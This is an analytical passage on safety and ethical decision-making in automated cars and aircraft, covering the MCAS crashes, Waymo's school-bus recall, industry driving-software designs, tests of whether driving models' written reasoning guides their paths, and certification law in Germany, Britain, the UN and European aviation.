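Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A program called MCAS was designed to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In both crashes that sensor gave readings that were far too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots corrected the trim.

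MCAS used no neural network or uncertain classification. A proof that it pushes the nose down whenever the measured angle exceeds the limit would have held on both flights, just as the proof about Ethan holds when the cameras miss the employee on the runway. Simple sensors and rules are therefore not enough if the program accepts a reading without checking it.

Boeing's redesign changed both the facts the system relies on and the action it takes. The new version compares the two sensors and does not act if they disagree by more than a few degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overpower it. The sensors are easy to compare because both report the same quantity in the same unit. On Uber's car, radar and lidar disagreed about what kind of object was ahead, and subtracting one reading from the other could not resolve that.

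### Robotaxis and school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after media reports that a driverless Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The following month, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 such incidents in a letter to Waymo. Writing for NHTSA, Topka (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in one incident, a Waymo car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

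Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behavior to a conflict between two priorities. The cars were supposed to wait for a stopped school bus, and they were also supposed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In logic the two might look like this:

Stopped(b) → O Wait(car, b)

Impeding(car, b) → O Proceed(car)

Both features were already in the software. The problem began with an August 2025 release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software could determine that a car waiting for a bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle and should drive on. Waymo changed the software so that avoiding obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

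This case comes closest to the problems that ethical planners are designed to solve. The reported fault lay partly in a prediction and partly in the ranking of two duties. If engineers had written both duties in a rulebook, they would have had to rank them or leave them explicitly unranked. A model checker that covered every combination of the two conditions would have found the conflict before the new predictions made it common, but someone would first have had to recognize that a car can "impede" a bus that is not trying to move. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and had updated every affected car by November 17, without a separate ethical planner. Companies have little reason to adopt one as long as they can fix individual priorities this quickly.

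Waymo's software changes apparently did not fully fix the problem. The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had announced the changes, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but violations continued into 2026.

One of them had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that does not determine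 the probable cause.

Here a person supplied the false fact, so ranking the duties correctly could not have prevented the violation. One possible safeguard is the Rensselaer group's likelihood levels, which rank a car's own perception above another agent's statement. With them, a car that had itself perceived flashing lights would have stayed put despite the answer. But a car that was certain of the lights would presumably not have asked. If the car was unsure, it needed a rule for cases where a single person's answer could endanger children, such as asking a second assistant or waiting until the bus drove off.

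The NTSB has since added a March 25 incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). Philip Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported completing the fix. The inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is consistent with later improvements, but schools close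 for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or an officer records it.

### Few cases and untested alternatives

These cases are too few and too unusual to show how often errors occur in facts, rules or actions. Investigators report on collisions and violations, not on trips where a tracker followed a pedestrian correctly or a rule prevented harm. None of the reports describes a vehicle with an ethical planner, so they cannot show that one failed or would have done better, but they do identify facts that such a planner would have needed.

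An accident usually has several causes, so researchers who reconstruct one can choose which cause to repair. In Tempe, better tracking, earlier braking or an attentive operator might each have prevented the collision. Knowing the outcome makes the choice easier. When Giancola and colleagues selected the premises for r2, they knew that the object was a person walking into the car's path, and they tested the design on an event where braking was the right response.

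A fairer test would run both reasoners on recordings of ordinary trips as well as near misses and count the unnecessary stops. Suppose r2 triggered hard braking unnecessarily once in every 1,000 trips. Over the 50,000 trips Uber's cars had made on the Tempe route, that would be 50 emergency stops, each with a risk that the driver behind could not stop in time. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind.

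## Cars and aircraft in service

Accident reports mainly describe the parts of a vehicle's software that failed. Developers also describe their systems in safety reports, papers and company posts, and these accounts are fairly consistent. Rules written by engineers remain as narrow checks, mostly on measured quantities such as distance and speed. Cost weights, training data and limits on where the vehicle may operate determine most trade-offs between people's interests.

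The main public documents from Waymo, Aurora, Mobileye, Tesla and NVIDIA describe no ethical planner. These companies publish little of their code, so some may have one that the documents omit. For example, Waymo's school bus recall revealed two competing duties that the company's general descriptions of its system do not mention.

### A learned driver and a separate check

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a human driver. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one large learned model interprets the sensor data and generates the car's path. A fast part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data, while a slower part, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the slower part can prompt the car to turn around even if the lanes are physically clear.

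Waymo's model passes much of its information internally as embeddings, long lists of numbers that people cannot read. It also outputs objects, their attributes and road elements, which Waymo says make it possible to validate the car's decisions while it drives. An ethical planner could use the same outputs, but the car's path also depends on the embeddings, so it may not match those outputs.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer a hard backstop but also describes it as AI-based, so a learned judgment may decide whether a path breaks a rule. The traffic laws are also an exception to the pattern of checks on measured quantities, because whether the car may enter an intersection can depend on how a neural network has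 classified the light. Waymo's posts do not list the rules or give the number of paths the layer rejects.

Waymo trains its driving software in simulation with rewards and penalties. A second program, the Critic, checks for undesirable driving, including unsafe or illegal maneuvers, jerky turns and uncomfortable braking. The rewards probably determine how many seconds of delay the car will accept to give a cyclist more room, but Waymo has not published how it weights the two.

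In 2025 Waymo claimed fewer than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. The company's own figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software and has a commercial interest in the question, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems creates risks, because even the best models hallucinate.

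### A few fixed rules and many learned preferences

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, describes its rules in more detail. In *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, its chief executive, Urmson (2024), argues that driving by logic alone is bound to fail. His example is a lane change into a small gap. A driver has to judge whether the car behind is slowing to make room and how urgent it is to reach the next exit, and Urmson sees no simple set of logical statements that gives the right answer.

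Aurora therefore writes only the clear rules by hand, and calls them invariants. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) describes how these invariants fit into the truck's decisions. One component proposes many paths the truck could physically drive. A second component ranks the paths, and the truck starts to follow the best one. This process repeats many times a second.

Aurora's documents list three such requirements: the truck must stop at red lights, must not leave the roadway, and must not avoid an expected collision by causing a new one. The third is close to an ethical principle, though Aurora presents it as a requirement of good driving and gives no moral argument for it. Read strictly, it would forbid diverting the runaway trolley toward one person to save two, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program permitted.

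Bagnell also points out that engineers can write a rule about the roadway only if the system has a meaningful notion of "roadway". Aurora addresses this grounding problem by having its software predict readable facts as intermediate steps. In *AI Transparency*, Bagnell (2024) gives the example of a truck that fails to move at a green light. Engineers can check whether it missed the light, misread the color, expected another driver to run a red light, or had the facts right but chose badly. A logic-based reasoner could use the same predictions as premises.

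Most of the ranking is learned from expert drivers. Under the maximum entropy model that Aurora uses, the probability that an expert chooses path τ depends on a learned reward r:

P(τ) = e^r(τ) / Σ e^r(τ′), summed over all proposed paths τ′

Suppose experts slowed down for a merging car in 60 of 100 similar situations and kept their speed in the other 40. To match these proportions, the model has to give slowing down a reward ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than keeping speed. Since the truck picks the path with the highest reward, it would slow down every time. If the experts had split 40 to 60, it would never slow down. So a small majority among the chosen drivers can become a fixed policy for a whole fleet, without anyone writing down how much the merging driver's interests count.

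Operating limits settle other questions in advance. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes terminals outside dense urban areas, which reduce the distance trucks drive off the highway. The company gives logistical reasons, but the choice also means its trucks meet fewer pedestrians.

### A safe distance as a formula

Mobileye supplies driver-assistance chips and software to carmakers. Its founder Amnon Shashua and two colleagues, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shaked Shammah, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. RSS turns common ideas of careful driving into five rules:

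- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on your right of way.
- Be careful where you cannot see far.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, RSS calculates the smallest safe distance to a car ahead in the same lane. It assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes at a rate it can always achieve:

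d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ is the speed of the car in front. ρ is the response time, a is the maximum acceleration during that time, b is the minimum braking of the car behind, and B is the maximum braking of the car in front.

Suppose two cars are traveling at 50 kilometers an hour, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 meters per second squared. The car behind travels 7.3 meters before it starts braking and another 29.6 meters while braking. The car in front needs 12.1 meters to stop, so the safe distance is about 25 meters. If the car behind is guaranteed to brake at 6 instead of 4, the distance falls to 15 meters. The formula does not determine this rate, so the designers must choose it. Gentler braking is easier on the passengers and on the driver behind, but it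 requires a longer gap, which slows traffic and encourages other drivers to cut in.

The 2017 paper argues that no collisions would occur if every road user followed the rules, but a car that follows them can still be hit by someone who does not. RSS therefore aims to keep a car from causing crashes, much like the rule against at-fault collisions that Censi and colleagues tested. The fifth rule also requires the car to avoid crashes that other people's mistakes would cause, with the same exception as Aurora's invariant.

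RSS uses mostly positions and speeds, so a car can follow the first rule without identifying whether the vehicle ahead is a van or a bus. The fourth rule can protect a child no sensor has detected. When a parked van blocks the view, the car must allow for a person emerging from behind it at a reasonable speed. Designers have to decide what speed is reasonable for a running child.

The formula cannot correct a wrong measurement. Mobileye addresses this by building two perception systems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each meant to be sufficient for driving on its own. The second system helps less when the same condition impairs both. Mobileye says its more advanced products use a driving policy based on RSS, but this claim is not evidence of how often the rules change what a car does.

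### Values learned from human driving

Tesla has moved furthest from written rules. Version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software reached customers in early 2024 and, according to the release notes, replaced more than 300,000 lines of code with a single end-to-end neural network for city streets. The version sold to car owners requires a driver to supervise it.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, wrote in an October 2025 post that human values are very hard to put into code and easier to learn from data. In his example, a car can either drive through a large puddle or briefly enter the oncoming lane, which appears empty. He called such choices "mini-trolley problems" and argued that a network trained on human driving learns what people value. He also wrote that the network can output readable information such as objects and occupied space. As with Waymo, engineers could apply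 a rule to that output, but the car's driving might not depend on the output.

A network trained on human driving can also learn bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because an earlier version of its software let them roll slowly through some all-way stops when it detected nobody nearby. Engineers had written that behavior as a feature, so they could switch it off. A network that learned it from drivers would have no such switch. Urmson, who sells a competing design, expects companies that claim to be end-to-end to add code for cases like this. It is unclear from Tesla's public descriptions whether its cars still use hand-written checks.

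### Reasoning written in words

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are not yet driving customers' cars, though they seem to offer what an ethical planner needs because they write out a reason with each path. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes them as large teacher models that run in data centers. Developers use them to train smaller models for vehicles, and NVIDIA expects the first production cars with such models around late 2026 or early 2027.

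A vision-language network takes the camera images and the car's recent motion as input. It then generates a sentence stating what the car should do and why, for example that it should move right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of the lane. A second network converts the first network's internal representation into 64 positions along the car's path over the next 6.4 seconds. That representation contains information that the sentence omits, and the path can depend on it.

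The largest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, can also output short labels such as "yield" or "stop". NVIDIA suggests that a conventional planner could use these labels, or a checking program could compare them with the path. On NVIDIA's own test clips, the speed labels overlapped with the correct ones by about 62 percent. *Alpamayo 1.5 10B*, NVIDIA's description of an earlier model, presents ethics as a standard that developers should test for before deployment, rather than as something the model reasons about.

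### Whether the words govern the path

A written reason is useful to an ethical planner only if changing the reason changes what the car does. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by rewriting the models' reasons. They kept the images the same, changed the stated decision (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), and measured how far the path moved, subtracting the effect of rephrasing the text. For scale, they also measured how far it moved when the model received blank camera images.

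| Model | Effect of changing the decision, as a share of the effect of blank images | Stated left or right matched the path |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

For Alpamayo-1.5, the path moved by 0.64 meters on average and its end point by 2.1 meters. Half a meter matters when a car passes a cyclist, but a car that followed the edited text would often move much further. At 30 kilometers an hour, a car that keeps its speed for 6.4 seconds ends up about 42 meters beyond one that brakes gently to a stop. Many of the edits changed only the direction, so 42 meters is not the expected average, but 2.1 meters suggests that the text usually had limited influence.

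For both Alpamayo models, the path matched the stated direction only about half the time. The test may exaggerate the mismatch, because it measured direction by where the path ended. On a road that bends right, a car can steer left around an obstacle and still end up to the right of where it was heading.

AutoVLA, a model from a different group, usually moved in the direction it stated, yet changing its text affected its path the least of the three models. Its text and path probably agree because both reflect the same images and driving instructions, so their agreement alone does not show that the reasoning guides the car.

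Manalu and colleagues also edited objects out of the images. When they removed the object that a model had cited, the new text no longer mentioned it. But the new path did not always match the new text. In one case, the stated maneuver changed from moving right to moving left while the path stayed about the same.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with texts that prescribed incompatible maneuvers, and the path did not change. They tried this on a single scene, so the result is consistent with the small average effect that Manalu and colleagues measured over hundreds of scenes. In *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025), removing written reasoning from training barely affected planning, while removing data on the car's own motion and its navigation instructions made planning much worse.

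*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) uses rewards to make a model's written reasoning and its path more consistent, and NVIDIA reports a 37 percent improvement. Manalu and colleagues tested the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which was not trained with rewards, and Alpamayo-1.5, which was. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to changes in the text, but its path matched its stated direction no more often. The smaller models for cars may further weaken the link between reasons and actions, since the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that a faster model can lose that link while keeping the driving performance gained from written reasoning.

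On this evidence, the car might still proceed even if an ethical planner changed the text from "proceed" to "yield for the child". The planner would have to check the path directly, as Waymo's validation layer does.

### Escaping the ground

Aircraft have carried automatic safety systems for much longer. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014 and later on the F-35. NASA's EVAA grew out of this work. Its ground monitor operates in much the same way, but Auto GCAS predicts only one escape maneuver, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up hard.

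Its developers ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The system exists to prevent crashes, but a fighter pilot may have good reasons to fly low, and an unnecessary pull-up could itself be dangerous. Engineers used the ranking to decide how late the system should intervene, and the software does not reason from it in flight.

In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and Auto GCAS pulled his F-16 out of the dive. By the early 2020s, Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. Auto GCAS has the strongest service record of any system in this section, and it achieved that record by applying one rule to altitude, speed and a map.

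### Collision avoidance by costs

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of successors to TCAS II, with versions for airliners and for unmanned aircraft. TCAS II relies on hand-written rules and time limits. For ACAS X, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory replaced much of that logic with a table computed before flight. They modeled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process and assigned penalties to near collisions and to advice that was unnecessary or changed. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft, looks up the expected penalty for each possible instruction, and selects the one with the lowest.

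As an illustration, let a near collision cost 1 and an instruction to climb cost 0.01.

| Risk without advice | Risk after climbing | Cost of staying silent | Cost of advising a climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.008 | 0.013 |

The system advises a climb in the first case and gives no alert in the second, although climbing would reduce the risk in both. The designers accept some risk because frequent false alarms would disturb traffic and lead pilots to ignore the system. ACAS X can also allow for uncertainty by averaging the costs over several possible positions. This is easier than averaging over what an object might be, because engineers know the typical errors in altitude and distance measurements.

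Logic is still used to check the table. In 2015, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues proved conditions under which an instruction is safe, and found situations in which the table's advice in an early version of ACAS X did not meet them. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks that imitate the table for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives only a few numbers, such as distance, angle and speed, so the researchers could state exactly which situations a property covers, but nobody has a formula that does the same for all images containing a person.

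Most airliners still carry the older TCAS II, so ACAS X has little public service history. TCAS II does not recommend maneuvers below about 1,000 feet, partly because a descent there could be fatal. This limit applied in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington, killing 67 people. TCAS II had alerted the airliner's crew to nearby traffic, but at that height it could not recommend a maneuver to avoid the collision.

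Aviation has an explicit ranking of duties for collision avoidance, but pilots carry it out. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew obeyed the air traffic controller and the other obeyed TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. International procedures now state clearly that pilots must follow TCAS when its instructions conflict with the controller's.

### An emergency landing without a pilot

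Garmin Autoland lands a small aircraft when the pilot no longer can. The FAA first certified it in 2020. A passenger can activate it with a button, or it can activate itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport by criteria such as distance, fuel, weather and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops the engine. Its designers had to decide in advance how to weigh the safety of a longer runway against getting a sick pilot to a doctor sooner.

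Garmin reported that its Autoland system was first used from start to finish in a real emergency in December 2025, when a King Air lost cabin pressure and landed near Denver. The operator said that the two pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system in control. One successful landing shows that the system can work outside tests, but it provides almost no evidence about how often the system would fail.

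Autoland does not detect people or vehicles on the runway. It relies on controllers and other pilots to hear its radio announcements and keep the runway clear. Auto GCAS checks for terrain and ACAS X checks for other aircraft, so none of the three systems would detect an airport employee on the runway.

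## Law and certification

Manufacturers gain little by adding an ethical planner unless the law requires it, and they cannot sell one without regulatory approval. Germany's traffic law includes an ethical rule for unavoidable accidents. Britain and the United Nations instead compare automated vehicles with careful human drivers, while aviation authorities focus on how engineers show that software is safe.

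### Germany's rule for unavoidable harm

In 2016 the German transport ministry appointed an ethics commission to draw up rules for automated driving. The commission's report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), puts human life above animals and property. In an unavoidable accident, it forbids software to distinguish between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition, or to offset victims against one another. It accepts that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. The ministry promised to implement the guidelines, according to Engadget's *Germany will implement ethical guidelines for self-driving tech* (2017).

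Germany's parliament made part of this binding in 2021. Section 1e of the road traffic act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce damage. If the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human lives, the system may not weight those lives further by personal characteristics.

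In logic, let a and b be any two maneuvers available in situation s:

1. Harmless(a, s) ∧ Harmful(b, s) → F Do(car, b)
2. RisksLife(b, s) ∧ ¬RisksLife(a, s) → F Do(car, b)
3. SameExceptPersonal(s, s′) → choice(s) = choice(s′)

The first formula forbids a harmful maneuver when a harmless one is available. It leaves out the duty to reduce damage, which needs a measure of severity. The second forbids a maneuver that risks a life when another would not. The third applies when every maneuver endangers someone. If two such situations differ only in the personal characteristics of the people involved, the car must choose the same maneuver in both. A single accident can't reveal a violation of the third formula, so a tester would have to run the software twice, for example with a child and then an adult in the same place.

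| Fact | Status under the German provision |
|---|---|
| Whether an object is a person, an animal or a thing | needed |
| Whether another vehicle has people in it | needed |
| What each maneuver would hit, and how hard | needed |
| How many people each maneuver endangers | not mentioned |
| Age, sex, disability and other personal characteristics | excluded as weights between lives |

Sensors often cannot detect whether a vehicle is occupied. A lidar can detect a van but usually not whether anyone is inside. Designers could assume that every moving vehicle has occupants, but that would be wrong for an empty robotaxi.

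The provision does not specify how probable a death must be for a maneuver to count as risking a life, or whether a car may endanger one person to spare two. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) calls the act's treatment of such dilemmas "(non-)regulation".

In ordinary traffic, the car needs some facts that it must ignore in a dilemma, such as a person's age. German traffic regulations require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children and older people, and section 1e requires the car to follow the rules for drivers, so its perception system has to recognize children. In a rule-based planner, engineers can restrict the predicate Child(x) to the rules about speed, and a reviewer can check that no other rule uses it. In an end-to-end network, a person's apparent age could influence the car's path in any situation, and nobody could rule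 this out by reading the network's weights.

A planner that treats everyone equally can't correct for unequal perception. If a car's detector misses children twice as often as adults, the car will endanger children more, even though no rule gives their lives less weight.

German law also doesn't let the software decide by itself to break a traffic law. If the car can't continue without breaking one, it must stop in the safest place it can find, turn on its hazard lights, and propose a maneuver to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. In Censi and colleagues' example of an obstacle in the lane, the supervisor would decide whether the car may cross the center line. The car must refuse a supervisor's maneuver that would endanger people. This safeguard also depends on perception, because the car can't refuse a maneuver to protect a person it hasn't detected.

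The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the car meets these requirements. The statute does not prescribe an explicit ethical planner or any other design. It lists data that the car's owner must store after an accident, including position, speed, weather and software version. The list does not include detected objects or the reasons for a maneuver, so an investigator might be unable to tell from these data whether the software had weighted one person's life below another's.

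### Careful and competent driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use when deciding whether to authorize a vehicle. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains the draft, and the consultation closed on September 9, 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027.

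The draft requires automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. Ten principles describe the expected behavior, such as obeying traffic law and responding to hazards early, but none requires explicit ethical reasoning. The Department for Transport also left out explainability, which it wants to address elsewhere in the framework. It set no numerical target because early deployments would be too small to show whether a vehicle had met one.

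One principle does concern how vehicles distribute risk. Vehicles should minimize risk to occupants and other road users and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Suppose a fleet reduced deaths among car occupants from 100 to 40 a year but raised deaths among cyclists from 10 to 15. Total deaths would fall by half, but the draft does not define "disproportionate", so someone would have to decide whether the increase in cyclist deaths is acceptable.

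Other principles require facts that common detectors do not output. For example, vehicles should be considerate around children and disabled people, and they should respond to instructions from emergency services. Autoware's twelve object classes include neither children nor police officers.

The United Nations adopted its rules on autonomous vehicles on June 24, 2026, as a UN Regulation and a parallel instrument, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The UN Regulation, which the British government expected to take effect in early 2027, uses a competent and careful human driver as its general standard.

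The UN rules rely mainly on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also have a safety management system and monitor vehicles in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold. The Department for Transport's summary of the requirements does not mention explicit ethical reasoning.

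A manufacturer could include a model-checking result in its safety case, for example as evidence that the car always gives way to a pedestrian it has detected. The manufacturer would need separate evidence that the car detects pedestrians. A company with an end-to-end network could instead support the overall claim with simulations and road tests. The safety-case approach therefore permits an ethical planner but gives companies no particular reason to add one.

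### Why aviation standards suit written rules

Most certified aircraft software follows DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the US body RTCA. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace each piece of code back to a requirement. They need more evidence for software whose failure would have more severe consequences.

At the most demanding level, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For the rule "turn left if a person is on the right and the left side is clear", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and two with only one condition false, a different one each time. A reviewer can read the rule, find its code and see what the tests covered.

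A neural network's code consists mostly of repeated multiplication and addition. Processing a single image may execute almost every line, so complete code coverage provides almost no evidence about whether the network detects people. Detection depends on millions of weights, and an engineer cannot trace any of them to a requirement such as "detect a kneeling person".

The lack of a link between requirements and weights is a problem even for a detector whose weights no longer change. *WG-114*, a page by EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic, but that is not quite the difficulty here, because such a detector can give the same output for the same image every time.

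A supplement called DO-333 allows formal proofs to replace some tests, which should make it easier to certify a planner that engineers can model-check. But engineers also have to establish the worst-case running time of critical software. This is easier for an agent like Ethan, which compares a short list of plans, than for a theorem prover whose search may never finish.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

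Under European and US guidance for large airplanes, the target probability of each catastrophic failure condition is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

DO-178C does not assign software a failure probability. It assumes that careful development and review will remove enough design mistakes for the level of danger involved. But a detector can miss people even when engineers have built it exactly as intended, so any calculation of the system's failure probability has to include those misses.

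Suppose an unmanned aircraft encounters a person on the runway once in 100,000 flight hours, and the authority treats hitting that person as catastrophic. To meet the target of at most one such collision per billion flight hours, the aircraft may fail to avoid the person in at most one of 10,000 encounters. If its detector misses 5 percent of people and nothing else can find them, the risk is 500 times too high, even with a perfect planner. Tests alone could not show in any practical amount of time that the aircraft meets the target.

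### Guidance for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a different kind of evidence for trained networks. EASA states in a paper for a September 2026 conference that a model's behavior cannot be separated from its data and learning process. Applicants would therefore have to document how they collected, selected and labeled the data, and whether it represents the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

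Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper on AI also includes an ethics-based assessment, whose published objectives mostly concern people who work with the system. EASA's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists risks such as emotional attachment, addictive behavior and manipulation of the user. An aircraft could meet the assessment's objectives without having any rule about whom to protect on a runway.

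Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper adds symbolic AI, which includes logic-based planners, along with reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. The formal rules lag behind it. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and it covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that knowledge-based and hybrid systems will follow. A logic-based planner connected to a neural detector is a hybrid system, so the first proposal does not cover it.

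The industry's own standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning is also unfinished. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards organization, has worked on it since 2019. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE still lists the document as a draft and now gives a target of December 31, 2026. Supporting material, including example uses, is targeted for June 2027.

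The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A readable planner would address part of that objection, but the detector that supplies its input would still be hard to inspect.

### Certifying the monitor instead

ASTM F3269 is a standard for run-time assurance, the design that NASA used for EVAA. The first edition (2017) covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended the approach to aircraft systems in general.

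An ethical planner and its neural detector could both be untrusted components in this design. Engineers would then have to show that the monitor prevents every dangerous result of the planner's and detector's mistakes. A monitor that relies on maps cannot do this for people on a runway, because maps don't show them.

If the ethical planner is the monitor, the applicant still has to certify the detector, as with a person-avoidance monitor in EVAA. F3269 therefore helps most with rules about terrain, boundaries and other aircraft.

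### Certification evidence from Liverpool

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues tried to produce evidence for applicants to submit to an aviation authority. Their agent, the Executive, made the high-level decisions for a simulated unmanned aircraft. They wrote 23 properties based on the Rules of the Air and on interviews with experts about good airmanship, such as checking the fuel before taxiing.

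Three rules about avoiding other aircraft became the same formula, in which ◇ means "eventually":

□ (B intruder → ◇ B avoiding)

Webster and colleagues checked that whenever the agent believes another aircraft is on a collision course, it eventually believes it has begun an avoidance maneuver. The formula they used sets no deadline and doesn't specify the direction of the turn, which a separate route planner chooses. They assumed the sensors were always accurate.

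They then added positions, speeds and headings to check compliance with a rule against flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. Their model contained one other aircraft, approaching head-on. The checker varied the sensor's range in one-meter steps between about 16,700 and 20,000 feet, and the two aircraft always stayed at least 500 feet apart. The check did not cover a sensor that failed to detect the other aircraft, and the model contained no people.

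This model initially let the aircraft change heading instantly, an error found by comparing it with a flight simulator. With a 20,000-foot sensor range, the model gave a minimum separation of 1,129 feet, while the simulator gave 820. After the researchers added a realistic turn rate, the model gave 929 feet, still 109 more than the simulator.

Model checking also found a mistake in the agent's program. The agent updated its fuel level at three points in a mission but deleted the old value at only two, so it could hold two different beliefs about its fuel and approve a route based on the wrong one. The simulated flights had missed this because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. The researchers corrected the program, and a new check, which took almost two hours, confirmed the repair.

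The study shows why a certification authority might want both kinds of evidence. But the researchers presented it as a proof of concept and did not report that any authority had accepted the results.

### What changes with a neural sensor

Certification favors a logic-based planner when trusted instruments supply its facts. When a neural detector supplies them, certification currently hinders the planner more than it helps. The applicant has to provide evidence for both the planner and the detector.

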